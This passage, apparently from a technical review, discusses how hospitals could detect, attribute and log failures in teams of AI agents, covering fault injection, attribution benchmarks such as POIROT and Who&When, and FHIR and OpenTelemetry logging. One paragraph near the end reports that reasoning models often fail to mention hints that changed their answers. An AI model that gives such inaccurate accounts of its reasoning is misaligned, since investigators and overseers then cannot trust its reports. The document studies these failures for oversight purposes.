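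Clinicians who receive too many alerts stop paying attention to them, a problem called alert fatigue. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, 2006) found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those overrides were reasonable because the alerts were irrelevant, but clinicians who see irrelevant alerts learn to dismiss the important ones too. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) found that primary care clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received during a visit.

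An auditor could add many more. In the example above, 12 of every 1,000 checks produced a false flag. If a consultation includes 20 such checks with independent errors, about one consultation in five would produce at least one false flag. MedAgentAudit's auditor found repeated opinions in 98% of cases, so a hospital that sent doctors every flag would interrupt them in almost every case. The hospital would have to decide which failures justify an interruption and which only need recording.

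Automation bias is the opposite problem, in which people accept a system's advice without checking it properly. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* by having 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

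Each radiologist saw only one suggestion, and the effect might be stronger if a panel agreed on it. Xie and colleagues also worry that human oversight will become a formality. Their review is qualitative, so it does not show how large either problem would be. A detector could create a similar problem if clinicians assumed that a case without an alert was safe, which the recall calculation suggests would be a mistake.

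Holding an order also has a cost. Baydili and colleagues stress that the value of a diagnostic system depends on how common the condition is, where the threshold lies, and what follows from false positives and false negatives. The same applies to a detector. If *p* is the probability that the order is harmful, a hold is worthwhile when:

*p* × harm prevented > (1 − *p*) × harm from delaying a correct order

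If *p* were 0.76, the hold would be worthwhile even when the harm prevented was only a third of the harm from delay. But many flagged discussions still lead to a safe order. If only one correct flag in five concerned a harmful order, *p* would fall to about 0.15, and the harm prevented would have to be more than five times the harm from delay. The calculation also assumes that the clinician makes the right decision and ignores the time the decision takes.

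Even an uncertain warning may justify holding a routine clinic letter, because the letter can wait until the afternoon. Antibiotics for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, are usually too urgent to hold. The system would need to contact a doctor immediately and reserve automatic holds for the most dangerous possibilities, such as a severe allergy or the wrong patient.

### Testing detectors with inserted faults

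A hospital can test a detector before use by inserting faults into a copy of the system. *When Messages Go Wrong* (2026) explains that many communication faults are too rare, too dependent on timing or too unsafe for testers to wait for them. A tester might delete an allergy from a summary, delay a message or send it to the wrong agent, and then see whether the detector responds. The tester already knows what went wrong and where, so experts don't have to work it out afterwards.

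Comparing runs of the same task with and without an injected fault helps with detection. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that keeps matched traces of both runs. The tool can disturb model calls, tool calls and messages between agents, but support for coordination faults is still in development.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *When Agentic Executions Fail* to test how well language models could diagnose faults from traces. They inserted ten types of fault into five non-clinical applications, including a database assistant and a recruitment assistant. The faults included failed tools, altered data, delayed or misdirected requests, and safety checks that let through requests they should have blocked. The dataset has 250 traces with a fault and 25 without.

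The best model, DeepSeek-v4-pro, identified the type of fault in 24.8% of cases. Smaller models scored 13.6–19.2%, not far above the 10% expected from guessing among ten types. No model identified both the type and location of the fault in more than 22% of cases. Naming a fault is harder than noticing that something is wrong, so an alarm that only flags a problem might be more accurate. The models had no training for the task, and newer ones may score higher.

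Failed safety checks were the hardest to recognize, because the trace recorded that the check had passed. Giving the models a matching trace without a fault improved their recognition of oversized responses by up to 55 percentage points, but did not solve the problem of failed safety checks. Hospitals would seldom have such a trace, because there is no fault-free version of the same patient's care to compare with.

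### Why natural errors may be harder to find

Poor results on inserted faults are a bad sign, but good results don't guarantee that a detector will find natural errors. Zhang and colleagues checked that each inserted fault had left its expected signal in the trace, although normal variation often masked delays between agents. They also deliberately excluded the models' own reasoning errors. A natural error may leave no comparable signal. For example, an agent can read "suspected allergy" and write "confirmed allergy" without any tool or message failing.

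Testers can also insert only the faults they think of, and may insert them in the wrong proportions. For example, Ghafouri inserted many wrong-patient errors, but in unmodified runs the checker found only missing laboratory lookups. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), a study of ordinary software testing, acknowledges that faults generated by language models may not fully represent real defects. The study removed trivial faults to reduce this problem, which makes the test harder but not necessarily more realistic.

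Testing detectors on realistic inserted faults may not be enough. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports an experiment in which a model was trained on errors inserted into multiplication problems. The inserted errors covered nearly all the mistakes the model made naturally, but training on them still failed to teach it to correct its own. The experiment concerned training, not detection, but it is a reason to test detectors on natural errors as well.

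The timing of a fault affects what a test can prove. Suppose a tester changes a potassium result, and the agent orders treatment before the true result becomes available. The agent has relied on false information but has not ignored contrary evidence. *SSCBench* (2026) argues that a test supports the claim that an agent ignored contrary evidence only if valid contrary evidence was visible before the agent first used the false fact. This distinction materially changed the results in 1,191 runs with inserted faults. Testers should apply the same standard to a detector, because it cannot recognize a contradiction before both pieces of evidence exist.

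A hospital can estimate how many natural errors its detector misses by asking clinicians to review a random sample of unflagged steps. If 3% of unflagged steps contain an error, a sample of 300 should include about nine. If careful reviewers find none, the true share is probably below 1%.

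## Tracing a failure to its source

When a detector flags a harmful order, the hospital still has to find out how the order came about. Failure attribution means identifying the agent, step or other component that caused a failure. In the penicillin case, the ordering agent ordered amoxicillin, but changing that agent might not fix the problem, because mention of the allergy had disappeared two steps earlier.

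### The decisive error

Research on attribution usually looks for the decisive error, the step whose correction would have prevented the failure. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, give the formal version. One agent acts at each step of a run, and *Z* is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. For each step *i*, imagine the same run with that step corrected and everything after it free to change. The step is decisive if the corrected run succeeds. If several steps qualify, the earliest one counts:

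*i*\* = min{*i* : *Z*(run with step *i* corrected) = 0}

In the penicillin case, step 1 is the summary that leaves out the allergy, step 2 is the choice of amoxicillin, and step 3 is the order. Correcting either of the first two steps would have prevented the failure. Step 1 is earlier, so it is the decisive error and the record agent is the source.

Treating the earliest step as the source of the failure is a convention, and that step isn't always the best place for a fix. An allergy check just before the order goes out would catch this omission and others like it, wherever they arose. The corrected runs are also usually hypothetical. For the standard benchmark, experts judged from the log whether a correction would have worked, instead of rerunning the system.

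### The Who&When benchmark

That benchmark, Who&When (2025), established the standard task, which is to identify the responsible agent ("who") and the decisive step ("when") from the log of a failed run. Of its 184 logs, 58 come from a hand-designed system and 126 from teams of agents that software assembled. The agents' tasks involve web searches and general reasoning, and none is clinical.

In October 2026, Liao and colleagues compared their method, EMFA, with ten others. The table shows four of the eleven, including CHIEF, an earlier 2026 method that uses a graph of causes to rank possible errors. The figures are percentages of correct answers. None of these methods was given the right answer to the original task.

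| Method | Agent, hand-designed | Step, hand-designed | Agent, automatic | Step, automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| One model reads the whole log | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
| CHIEF | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| EMFA | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

The best results in the comparison were about 74% and 69% for identifying the agent at fault, and 33% and 50% for identifying the step. A hospital could use the identified agent to decide which product to examine, but if it relied on the identified step, it would often look at the wrong message. On the hand-designed logs, EMFA found the correct step in only two more of the 58 logs than CHIEF did.

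*DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a slightly higher step-level result of 53.2% on the automatic logs. However, its method appears to use the right answer to the task, which investigators may not have, and its best result on the hand-designed logs was 24.1%. Those logs average about 52 steps, compared with 9 for the automatic logs, and the record of a hospital stay could easily be longer still.

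### How newer methods search a log

*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma et al., 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, sorts attribution methods by their main technique. Some learn from large collections of labelled failures, which researchers often create by inserting errors into successful runs. Others follow a fixed diagnostic procedure, such as narrowing the search to one part of the log before choosing a step. A third group estimates how the outcome would have changed if a particular step had been different. Many methods combine these techniques.

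EMFA combines a fixed procedure with questions about corrected steps. Applied to the allergy case, it would work roughly like this:

1. Find the step where the failure became visible, which is the prescription for amoxicillin.
2. Trace the information backwards, from the prescription to the treatment choice, the summary and the original letter.
3. Go forwards again and mark where an error entered, passed on unchanged or disappeared. The letter is correct, the summary introduces the error, and the treatment choice passes it on.
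4. Select up to two suspect steps from this trail, and up to two more from any loops in which agents kept repeating an action without progress.
5. Ask a language model whether a minimal repair of each suspect step would have prevented the failure.

EMFA's accuracy seems to depend mostly on tracing the information. Without the suspects from that trail, it found the right step in only one of the 58 hand-designed logs. The suspects from loops mattered more in the automatic logs, where removing them reduced step-level accuracy from 50.0% to 33.3%.

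EMFA did best with GPT-4o, an old model by 2026 standards, possibly because Liao and colleagues developed their instructions with it. With the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash, EMFA found the step in only 40.5% of the automatic logs. A hospital using such a tool would need to retest it after upgrading the model.

### How POIROT works

All of these methods examine the agents' work from outside. Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues (2026), in *POIROT*, tested whether the agents involved could find the source themselves. An agent already has the information from its own part of the case, so no outside evaluator needs to read everything. The full protocol has five phases:

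1. Hazard space: a separate language model reads a description of the system and lists each component where a failure could start, including software, equipment and people. An accusation is then a row of zeros and ones, with a 1 for each accused component.
2. Self-assessment: each agent reviews the messages it sent or received. It reports on its own behaviour, describes any problems in other agents' work, and names suspects if it has any.
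3. Interrogation: the agents receive a summary of all the reports, which highlights components that more than one agent suspected. They can then question each other.
4. Private vote: each agent accuses one component, several or none, without seeing the other votes.
5. Weighted count: software adds up the votes and names the components with the highest scores.

The weight of an agent's vote is

*w* = β + ½(1 − *d*/*N*)

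where *N* is the number of components and β is a minimum weight, which the researchers set at 0.25. The distance *d* is the number of positions in which the vote differs from one that accuses only the voter. An agent that accuses only itself therefore gets the maximum weight, on the theory that it knows its own work best.

Suppose a system has seven components, including agents that act as a doctor, a chief of rehabilitation and a physiotherapist.

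| Voter | Accuses | *d* | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Doctor | 0 | 0.75 |
| Chief | Doctor | 2 | 0.607 |
| Physiotherapist | Physiotherapist | 0 | 0.75 |

The Chief's vote has a 1 in the Doctor's position and a 0 in the Chief's own, so its distance is 2 and its weight is 0.25 + ½(1 − 2/7) = 0.607. The Doctor scores 0.75 + 0.607 = 1.357 and the Physiotherapist scores 0.75, so POIROT identifies the Doctor as the source of the failure.

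A simple count would also have named the Doctor, by two votes to one. Replacing the weights with a simple count didn't change the result in any of the researchers' tests. The weights differ so little that they could matter only when two components have almost the same number of votes.

### The clinical test

RehabTeam is a simulated clinic where synthetic patients, all children with cerebral palsy, practise walking with the help of a robot. The Doctor agent assesses the child, the Chief chooses a therapy plan, and the Physiotherapist interprets the robot's readings. The other four components are the robot, the patient, the parent and the communication channels.

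Dellibarda Varela and colleagues inserted five faults:

- the Doctor reports a pain score of 1 out of 10 instead of 3.5, and dismisses the plan designed for the child
- the Chief chooses the right plan but makes it too intense
- the Physiotherapist cites research selectively to justify too many sessions
- the robot reports a false deficit in the child's sense of body position
- the parent presses for more sessions than the protocol allows.

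Each of the 15 scenarios contained one, two or all five of these faults. The researchers ran each scenario ten times with every version of the protocol, and an answer counted as correct only if it named all the faulty components and no others. They compared POIROT with a single evaluator, the same language model reading the whole log at once. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Version | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | GPT-OSS 120B | GPT-OSS 20B |
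|---|---|---|---|
| Single evaluator | 17.3 | 32.0 | 12.7 |
| Agents vote from their own logs | 32.0 | 40.7 | 29.3 |
| Agents vote after self-assessment | 63.3 | 46.7 | 30.7 |
| Agents vote after reading all the reports | 58.0 | 44.7 | 32.0 |
| Full protocol, with interrogation | 42.0 | 29.3 | 18.7 |

With DeepSeek, the full protocol was right in 42.0% of runs, compared with 17.3% for the single evaluator. Its accuracy fell to 29.0% when there was more than one fault, which was still the best result of the three models. Independent voting after self-assessment was right in 63.3% of runs overall and 52% of those with several faults, but it never solved the pair of faults by the Chief and the Physiotherapist or the pair by the Physiotherapist and the robot.

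On the automatic logs of Who&When, independent voting with DeepSeek identified the right agent in 55.4% of cases. EMFA scored 55.6% with the closely related DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so questioning the agents has no clear advantage over analysing the log from outside on these logs.

RehabTeam also leaves out the errors that are hardest to assign to one agent. Each inserted fault is a mistake by a single component, and no scenario puts a fault in the communication channels, although they are one of the seven possible sources. The results therefore show how well POIROT can trace one agent's mistake through a team, but they provide little evidence about errors in handoffs, such as the loss of information about a patient's allergy.

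### Why interaction lowered accuracy

Reading one another's reports made the agents vote more alike. With DeepSeek, all three cast the same vote in 39% of runs before they read the reports and in 69% afterwards. Accuracy fell slightly, which could be chance. The interrogation that followed reduced accuracy in the clinical test by 13 to 16 points with every model. The agents then agreed less often, but they also wrongly blamed more components. With DeepSeek, the average vote wrongly blamed 0.2 to 0.3 components before interrogation, depending on the agent, and 0.5 to 0.6 after it.

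A second test, on a simulated trading firm with twelve agents, shows that sharing reports can by itself make agents worse at finding a fault. The firm's data feed included company results from after the simulated date, an obvious but harmless oddity. When the agents voted independently, each usually named the component it considered most at fault, and the vote identified the right one in 85.3% of runs with DeepSeek. The agents then read that most of the others suspected the Fundamentals Analyst, the agent that used the feed. Many added it to their votes while still naming the component actually at fault. The Fundamentals Analyst then had at least as many votes as that component, and accuracy fell to 36.3%.

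People who see others' choices before making their own sometimes give up a correct view to follow the crowd. The trading agents mostly kept their own view and added the crowd's to it. They had also started listing whatever looked odd instead of naming what had caused the failure. In a hospital, agents could similarly flag a wrong time stamp on a harmless blood test. Agents in diagnostic panels also repeat each other's views, though a diagnosis can at least be checked against later test results.

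The harm from sharing depended heavily on that oddity, which the clinical test did not have. On Who&When, where the logs are short, neither sharing nor interrogation had a significant effect. The full protocol was not significantly better than independent voting in any test, and it used twice as many tokens in the clinical test with DeepSeek. These results are a good reason to collect each agent's account separately and leave out the discussion.

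### Why the single evaluator missed the Doctor

When the Doctor was the only faulty component, the single evaluator failed in all ten runs with each of the three models. In cases that involved the Doctor, it typically blamed a later agent or found no fault. The full protocol had the same problem with DeepSeek, failing in all ten runs, so the worked example above is more favourable than the real results.

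Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reported this pattern but did not test an explanation for it. The other agents may take the Doctor's false pain score as their starting point. Their later messages would then be consistent with the score, so a reader of the log would find few contradictions, and the unsuitable therapy plan would appear only when another agent writes it down. An allergy missing from a record agent's summary would have the same effect.

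The length of the log is a less likely explanation, because the evaluator used only about 8,000 to 27,000 tokens per case. The models could also find the fault. When the agents voted directly from their own logs, without any self-assessment, they collectively identified the Doctor in seven of ten runs with DeepSeek and in all ten with GPT-OSS 120B. Each agent had read only the messages it had sent or received, which may have made the Doctor's mistake easier to notice.

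### Whether the comparison was fair

POIROT's final count uses the true number of faulty components, so if two are at fault, it selects the two with the highest scores. The evaluator's published prompt doesn't include this number and refers only to the "component(s)" that originated the fault. That prompt was written for the trading test. The paper doesn't include a clinical version, but the evaluator probably wasn't given the number in the clinical test either.

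Knowing how many components are faulty makes the task much easier. With seven components, there are 128 possible answers, so a random guess would be right less than 1% of the time. If the number of faults is known, there are only seven possible answers for one fault and 21 for two or five faults. Across the 15 scenarios, a random guess would then be right about 8% of the time.

It also hides mistakes in the votes. Suppose the Doctor is the only culprit. One agent accuses only the Doctor, another accuses the Doctor and the patient, and the third accuses the Doctor and the robot. Only the first vote is correct, but if the number of culprits is known to be one, counting the votes will still identify the Doctor. If the evaluator accused the Doctor and the robot, its answer would be wrong.

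The 25-point gap between the full protocol and the evaluator is therefore probably too large. Giving the evaluator the number, or making POIROT estimate it, could show by how much. A hospital would not know the number in advance, so even the 63.3% for independent voting may be optimistic. The finding that interrogation does harm is more reliable, because every version of POIROT received the same help.

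### Whether there is a single culprit

A count of faults is less useful if experts can't agree on what the faults were. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) argues that many failures have several reasonable explanations. In March 2026 the same team published MP-Bench, a benchmark of 289 logs from tasks similar to those in Who&When. Three experts independently examined every step in each log. They marked whether the step had helped cause the failure, gave a reason and described what the agent should have done.

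The experts disagreed about the source of the failure in up to about 60% of cases. They often had different ideas about the right way to do the task. For example, one expert might blame an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another considers that a reasonable way to start.

Experts could disagree about the allergy case in the same way. A pharmacist might say that a treatment agent should always check allergies in the original record, and blame it for relying on a summary. A software engineer might blame the record agent, arguing that the summary exists so that the treatment agent doesn't have to check the original. They can't settle this from the log, because they disagree about what each agent's job was.

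MP-Bench preserves disagreements among experts by ranking steps by the share of experts who blamed them. Steps that all three experts blamed come first for repair, followed by those that two blamed. In Who&When, the experts discussed each case until they agreed on one label, so the benchmark marks a method wrong for giving any other answer, even one that some of them may have supported at first.

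In and colleagues conclude that language models are better at attribution than earlier benchmarks suggested, especially if they analyse the same log several times. But scores on the two benchmarks aren't comparable, because a method can give several answers on MP-Bench and more than one can be right. Disagreement among three experts may also mean that one made a mistake. Still, if specialists disagree this often, a tool that gives only one name will make the attribution seem more certain than it is.

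### Three reasons attribution can fail

It helps to know why an investigation has no clear answer, because each reason calls for a different response.

| Reason | Clinical example | Useful response |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete record | A triage line sends only "routine appointment", with no sign of what it knew about the patient | Obtain or keep better records |
| Unclear decisive step | Experts disagree about whether the treatment agent should have checked the allergy itself | Define each agent's duties |
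| Diffuse causation | Several errors contribute, and no single correction explains the outcome | Report all the contributing steps |

An incomplete record is the most basic problem. Qi and colleagues cite evidence that attribution of failures gets worse when parts of a run are not visible. Better records do not help when the decisive step is unclear, since experts can read the same complete log and still disagree about which step caused the failure.

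Diffuse causation means responsibility for the outcome is spread over several steps. Suppose the record agent leaves the patient's penicillin allergy out of its summary and, separately, the ordering agent multiplies the amoxicillin dose by ten. If only the summary had been correct, the patient would have received a different antibiotic at ten times the dose, and if only the dose had been correct, the patient would still have received amoxicillin, which is a penicillin. Neither correction alone would have prevented harm, so no step meets the usual definition of a decisive error.

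For such cases, Wang and colleagues choose the step whose correction would improve the outcome most. Their method corrects the log one step at a time from the beginning, and a language model simulates the result. If *S*(*i*) is the similarity between that result and the right answer after the first *i* corrections, the credit for step *i* is *S*(*i*) − *S*(*i* − 1). In one log, a search agent returned incomplete information, an orchestrator passed it on without checking, and a third agent made up a solution. Correcting either of the first two steps would have helped, but the method chose the third because correcting it would have helped most.

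The result can depend on the order of the errors. In the antibiotic example, suppose *S* measured the patient's safety. Restoring the allergy information would leave the patient in danger until the dose was also corrected. The ordering agent would get all the blame because its error came last, although both errors mattered equally. Similarity in wording is also a poor measure of harm, because "500 mg" and "5,000 mg" look almost the same.

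The earliest-step rule can be just as arbitrary. In the case of the woman with two anticoagulant orders, cancelling either order would have prevented the double treatment. Under the rule, the fault lies with the cardiology agent because it placed its order one second before the thrombosis agent did, but the real problem was that the system let both orders through.

Some failures have no faulty step. In the simulated clinic, an investigator could blame an agent for using the unchecked waiting list, but no log entry would show that the task of checking it was missing. Qi and colleagues note that most attribution methods still assume one cause and one effect. For coordination errors, listing the contributing steps and missing checks would often be more accurate than naming one agent.

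### Cause and responsibility

Even a correct attribution only identifies where a change would have led to a different outcome. Legal or professional responsibility depends on who had a duty to the patient and whether they met it.

In RehabTeam, the benchmark treats the parent's pressure for extra sessions as a fault because it pushes the therapy beyond safe limits. But a parent who asks for more treatment and cites published research has arguably done nothing wrong, and it is the clinical team's job to weigh the request. The choice of model can also affect whether POIROT attributes the failure to the parent. In 50 runs of the full protocol where the parent was a source of the failure, it did so 31 times with DeepSeek and never with GPT-OSS 20B.

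An attribution can also leave out the people responsible. If the record agent's summary omits an allergy, the decisive error is attributed to a program, which has no professional duties. An inquiry might examine the company that limited the length of the summaries, the hospital that connected the agents without an allergy check, or the doctor who signed the prescription. It would need contracts, test results and hospital policies as well as the log.

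Wang and colleagues describe their method as an aid to diagnosis and warn against using it to assign accountability without human oversight. The error rates in the comparison by Liao and colleagues support this warning, since even the best methods named the wrong agent in 26% to 31% of logs. Methods with that error rate may help an investigator decide which messages to read first, but they are far too unreliable for deciding whom to discipline or sue.

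## Logging agent interactions and reporting failures

An investigator can trace a failure only if there is a record of what the agents exchanged, which a log of final outputs leaves out. For the woman with two anticoagulant orders, such a log would show only the orders for apixaban and rivaroxaban. A pharmacist could see that the combination is dangerous but not how both drugs came to be ordered.

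Final outputs don't show what information each agent had or received. An order for amoxicillin looks the same whether the record agent never found the penicillin allergy or found it and didn't pass it on, so a reviewer with a log of only final outputs couldn't tell whether the failure was a coordination error. Sometimes the final output doesn't show that anything went wrong, as in many of Ghafouri's wrong-patient runs.

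### What a trace needs

| Field | What an investigator cannot tell without it |
|---|---|
| Patient and case identifiers | Whether two entries concern the same woman and the same admission |
| Agent and model version | Whether an upgrade changed the agent's behaviour |
| Input received | Whether the agent had seen the other order |
| Source of each claim | Whether "new clot" came from today's scan or an old letter |
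| Output | What the agent ordered or passed on |
| Tool calls | Whether the agent searched the order list |
| Time | Whether it searched before or after the other order |
| Authority to act | Whether it could place the order or only suggest it |
| Dissent | Whether another agent objected |
| Human changes | Whether a doctor approved, altered or cancelled the order |

Disagreements and changes made by people are easy to lose because the final version of an order or summary replaces earlier ones. Xie and colleagues list a proposal to record messages between agents in ordinary language so that people can read them after an incident. The records also need fixed fields so that software can search thousands of messages for one patient or one version of an agent.

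### The anticoagulant conflict as a log

In this invented log, every entry has the same hospital number and admission number. The order list has a version number that rises by one whenever the list changes.

| Time | Who | Input received | Output | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | Cardiology agent 2.1 | Order list, version 41: no anticoagulant | None | Read orders |
| 10:00:02 | Thrombosis agent 1.4 | Order list, version 41: no anticoagulant | None | Read orders |
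| 10:00:05 | Cardiology agent 2.1 | Clinic note on atrial fibrillation | Apixaban order; list becomes version 42 | Order stroke prevention |
| 10:00:06 | Thrombosis agent 1.4 | Today's leg scan | Rivaroxaban order; list becomes version 43 | Order clot treatment |
| 10:25:00 | Ward doctor | Order list, version 43 | Cancels apixaban as a duplicate; list becomes version 44 | Change any order |

Both agents read version 41 of the medication list. When the rivaroxaban order arrived, the list was already at version 42, which included apixaban. The log therefore shows a race condition.

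The input is the field that makes this failure traceable. Without it, the first two lines would disappear and the log would show only two orders a second apart and a correction. At least three explanations would then fit, and each calls for a different repair:

- The thrombosis agent read the list too early, so the system should check each order as it enters the list.
- It saw apixaban and ignored it, so the hospital should correct or replace the agent.
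- It never read the list, so the system should block orders from agents that haven't done so.

A log entry for reading the order list needs the list's version number to show whether the agent received an old copy. Other missing details would matter less here. For example, an investigator could still recognize the race condition without the authority column, but would need it to decide whether both agents should have been able to order anticoagulants.

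### Health data standards

Hospitals can use an existing format for all of this. HL7, an international standards organization, maintains FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard way for health software to exchange data. FHIR divides data into types of record called resources, two of which are useful for logging.

AuditEvent records who did what. HL7's *Resource AuditEvent*, in the draft for the next release of FHIR, requires each entry to give the type of event, the time of recording, the participants and the system that reported it. The patient, the data used and the policy that authorized the action are optional. HL7 recommends that every application involved make its own entry, since a missing participant or conflicting entries can reveal a problem. It also recommends that each entry refer to a specific version of the data, which would preserve "version 41" in the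 worked log. According to HL7, servers would not generally allow anyone to change or delete these entries.

Provenance records where a piece of data came from. For the apixaban order, it could name the cardiology agent as the author and the clinic note as the source. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide still in development, adapts it for AI at two levels:

1. **A label:** every record that AI has influenced must carry a code meaning "Artificial Intelligence asserted". The code does not identify the AI or show whether a clinician checked its work.
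2. **Provenance:** an optional entry can name the AI system and its version, the prompt, the patient data it received, the time and any human reviewer.

A recent revision also adds a field for the certainty of an AI's inference. This could help prevent the loss of uncertainty seen in the penicillin case, provided the next agent reads the field.

Making Provenance optional weakens one of the guide's own uses, which is helping a hospital find every record that a faulty model produced. A search of Provenance would miss any record that has only the label, because the label does not identify the model. The guide relies on each product to declare its own use of AI and offers no way to detect undeclared use.

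### Extending the standards to chains of agents

The guide does not yet cover chains of AI systems, in which one system's output becomes another's input. Health Samurai's *Agents on FHIR* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 6 August, John Moehrke, who works on the guide, acknowledged the gap and agreed to add a note that this version does not cover such chains. The question arose from a telephone agent that fills in a questionnaire. Gino Canessa of Microsoft pointed out that the agent would need three Provenance entries, for transcribing the call, extracting the facts and completing the form.

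Malte Sussdorff, a developer in Germany, already saves intermediate output in a product that about ten doctors use in two practices. One program turns the doctor's speech into text, and another replaces identifying details. A language model then suggests entries for the patient record, which the doctor approves. The system saves the transcript as a separate record, with its own Provenance, before the next step uses it. If a doctor dictated "suspected allergy" and the proposed entry read "confirmed allergy", an investigator could see which step changed the wording.

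Sussdorff's arrangement is the closest of these projects to a log of handoffs in everyday care, but one team controls the whole chain and can decide what every step saves. It also records a pipeline, where agents don't vote or object. A log for a panel of agents would also need to record dissent.

Draft work in Austria goes further on log security. HL7 Austria's *Resource Profile* (2026) adapts AuditEvent so that an entry can list an AI system as both participant and source, along with start and end times and the reference databases the system used. Each entry can carry a digital signature, which would reveal later tampering but not an error in the original entry. HL7 Austria's *Trust AI Transparency Implementation Guide* (2026), a draft dated 2 October, also includes human oversight in its scope. Both are early versions, so a hospital that adopted them now should expect changes.

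### OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry is an open standard that programmers use to record how software runs. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one operation and when it started and ended. Linked spans form a trace, so a programmer can see, for example, that an orchestrator called a record agent, which then searched a database.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* standardize the names of fields for AI agents, including those for the agent's identifier and version, the model, the conversation and any error. The messages that the model received are collected only if programmers switch this on. With the default settings, a trace could therefore show that the thrombosis agent ran at 10:00:02 but not that the order list it received contained no anticoagulants. The conventions are general-purpose, so a hospital would also have to add its own fields for the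 patient, clinical authority and dissent.

These conventions are still changing. The database company Greptime (2026) lists a new event type for evaluations, which might suit an auditor's flags, and a later distinction between calls to remote agents and calls within one program. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not officially released a version from it by 21 August. A hospital should also log which version of the conventions it uses, because the same field may have different names before and after an upgrade.

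| | AuditEvent | Provenance for AI | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Who did what, and when | Where a record came from | How the software ran |
| Version of the order list that the agent read | Yes, if the entry refers to it | Yes, if the product records it | Only if the hospital collects message content |
| Model behind the agent | Through a link to the AI system | Yes | Yes |
| Tool calls | Partly | No | Yes |
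| Another agent's objection | No dedicated field | No dedicated field | Only within message content |

No single standard covers the worked log. AuditEvent and OpenTelemetry together come close, provided that both use the same identifier for each step.

### What can go wrong with a good log

In the worked log, one system wrote every line. If the hospital bought the two agents from different companies, each company would hold only its own agent's entries, perhaps under different patient numbers. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organization governs from those that several organizations share under agreed rules. In a shared system, no organization can impose controls on the whole. A hospital therefore has the most influence before it buys, when it can make access to traces a condition of the contract.

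Clocks on separate systems may also be out of sync. If the thrombosis agent's clock ran two seconds slow, its log would put the rivaroxaban order at 10:00:04, a second before the apixaban order. Under the rule that assigns fault to the earliest decisive step, the fault would then move from the cardiology agent to the thrombosis agent. The Austrian profile recommends a common time source. Version numbers are even better for establishing the order of events on a shared list because they don't depend on clocks.

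An agent's explanation of its choice is less reliable than a record of its inputs. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may disclose such influences more often, but an investigator should still check stated reasons like any other output. If the thrombosis agent wrote "no other anticoagulant on order", the entry for version 41 confirms that it had grounds for this.

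A complete trace also creates a second copy of much of the patient record. Prompts can contain names, diagnoses and test results, so HL7 warns that systems should protect them. Xie and colleagues add that frequent exchanges between agents give attackers more points of entry. Sussdorff's system replaces names with codes before the language model receives the text. This reduces the risk, but the hospital must keep the key to the codes so it can match the trace to the patient.

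Text traces take little storage. The rehabilitation cases that Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested took up to about 27,000 tokens each. At roughly four characters per token, that is about 0.1 megabytes, so 1,000 cases of that size a day would fill about 40 gigabytes a year. Scans are far larger, but a trace can link to the original scan instead of copying it, as long as the hospital keeps the version the agent used.

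### Legal duties

The EU AI Act has the most detailed logging rules, but most of them do not apply yet. They cover high-risk systems, which include those used for emergency patient triage and many AI medical devices. An amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as triage, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

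| Rule | Duty | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26 | Developers and hospitals must keep the logs they control for at least six months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or 10 after a death | Little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply |
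| EU Medical Device Regulation, Article 87 | Manufacturers must report serious incidents, generally within 15 days, or 10 after a death | In force |
| US HIPAA Security Rule | Hospitals must record and examine activity in systems with electronic patient information | In force |
| US medical device reporting rule | Manufacturers have 30 days to report deaths, serious injuries and some malfunctions; hospitals have 10 working days for deaths and serious injuries | In force |

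*Harnessing AI for Health and Economic Competitiveness* summarizes guidance under which a medical device's class in EU device law determines whether the AI Act's high-risk duties apply. The Act leaves most reports of injuries from such devices to the Medical Device Regulation.

None of these rules expressly requires a log of exchanges between agents. Article 12 comes closest, because it covers events that help to identify risks. If a company sells several agents as one high-risk system, the messages between them arguably count as such events. If a hospital buys a cardiology agent and a thrombosis agent separately, each company must provide logging for its own product, but the Act does not clearly require anyone to combine the two logs. HIPAA's rule is broad enough to include messages between agents but doesn't mention them, and a hospital could reasonably read it as requiring only a log of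 access to patient data.

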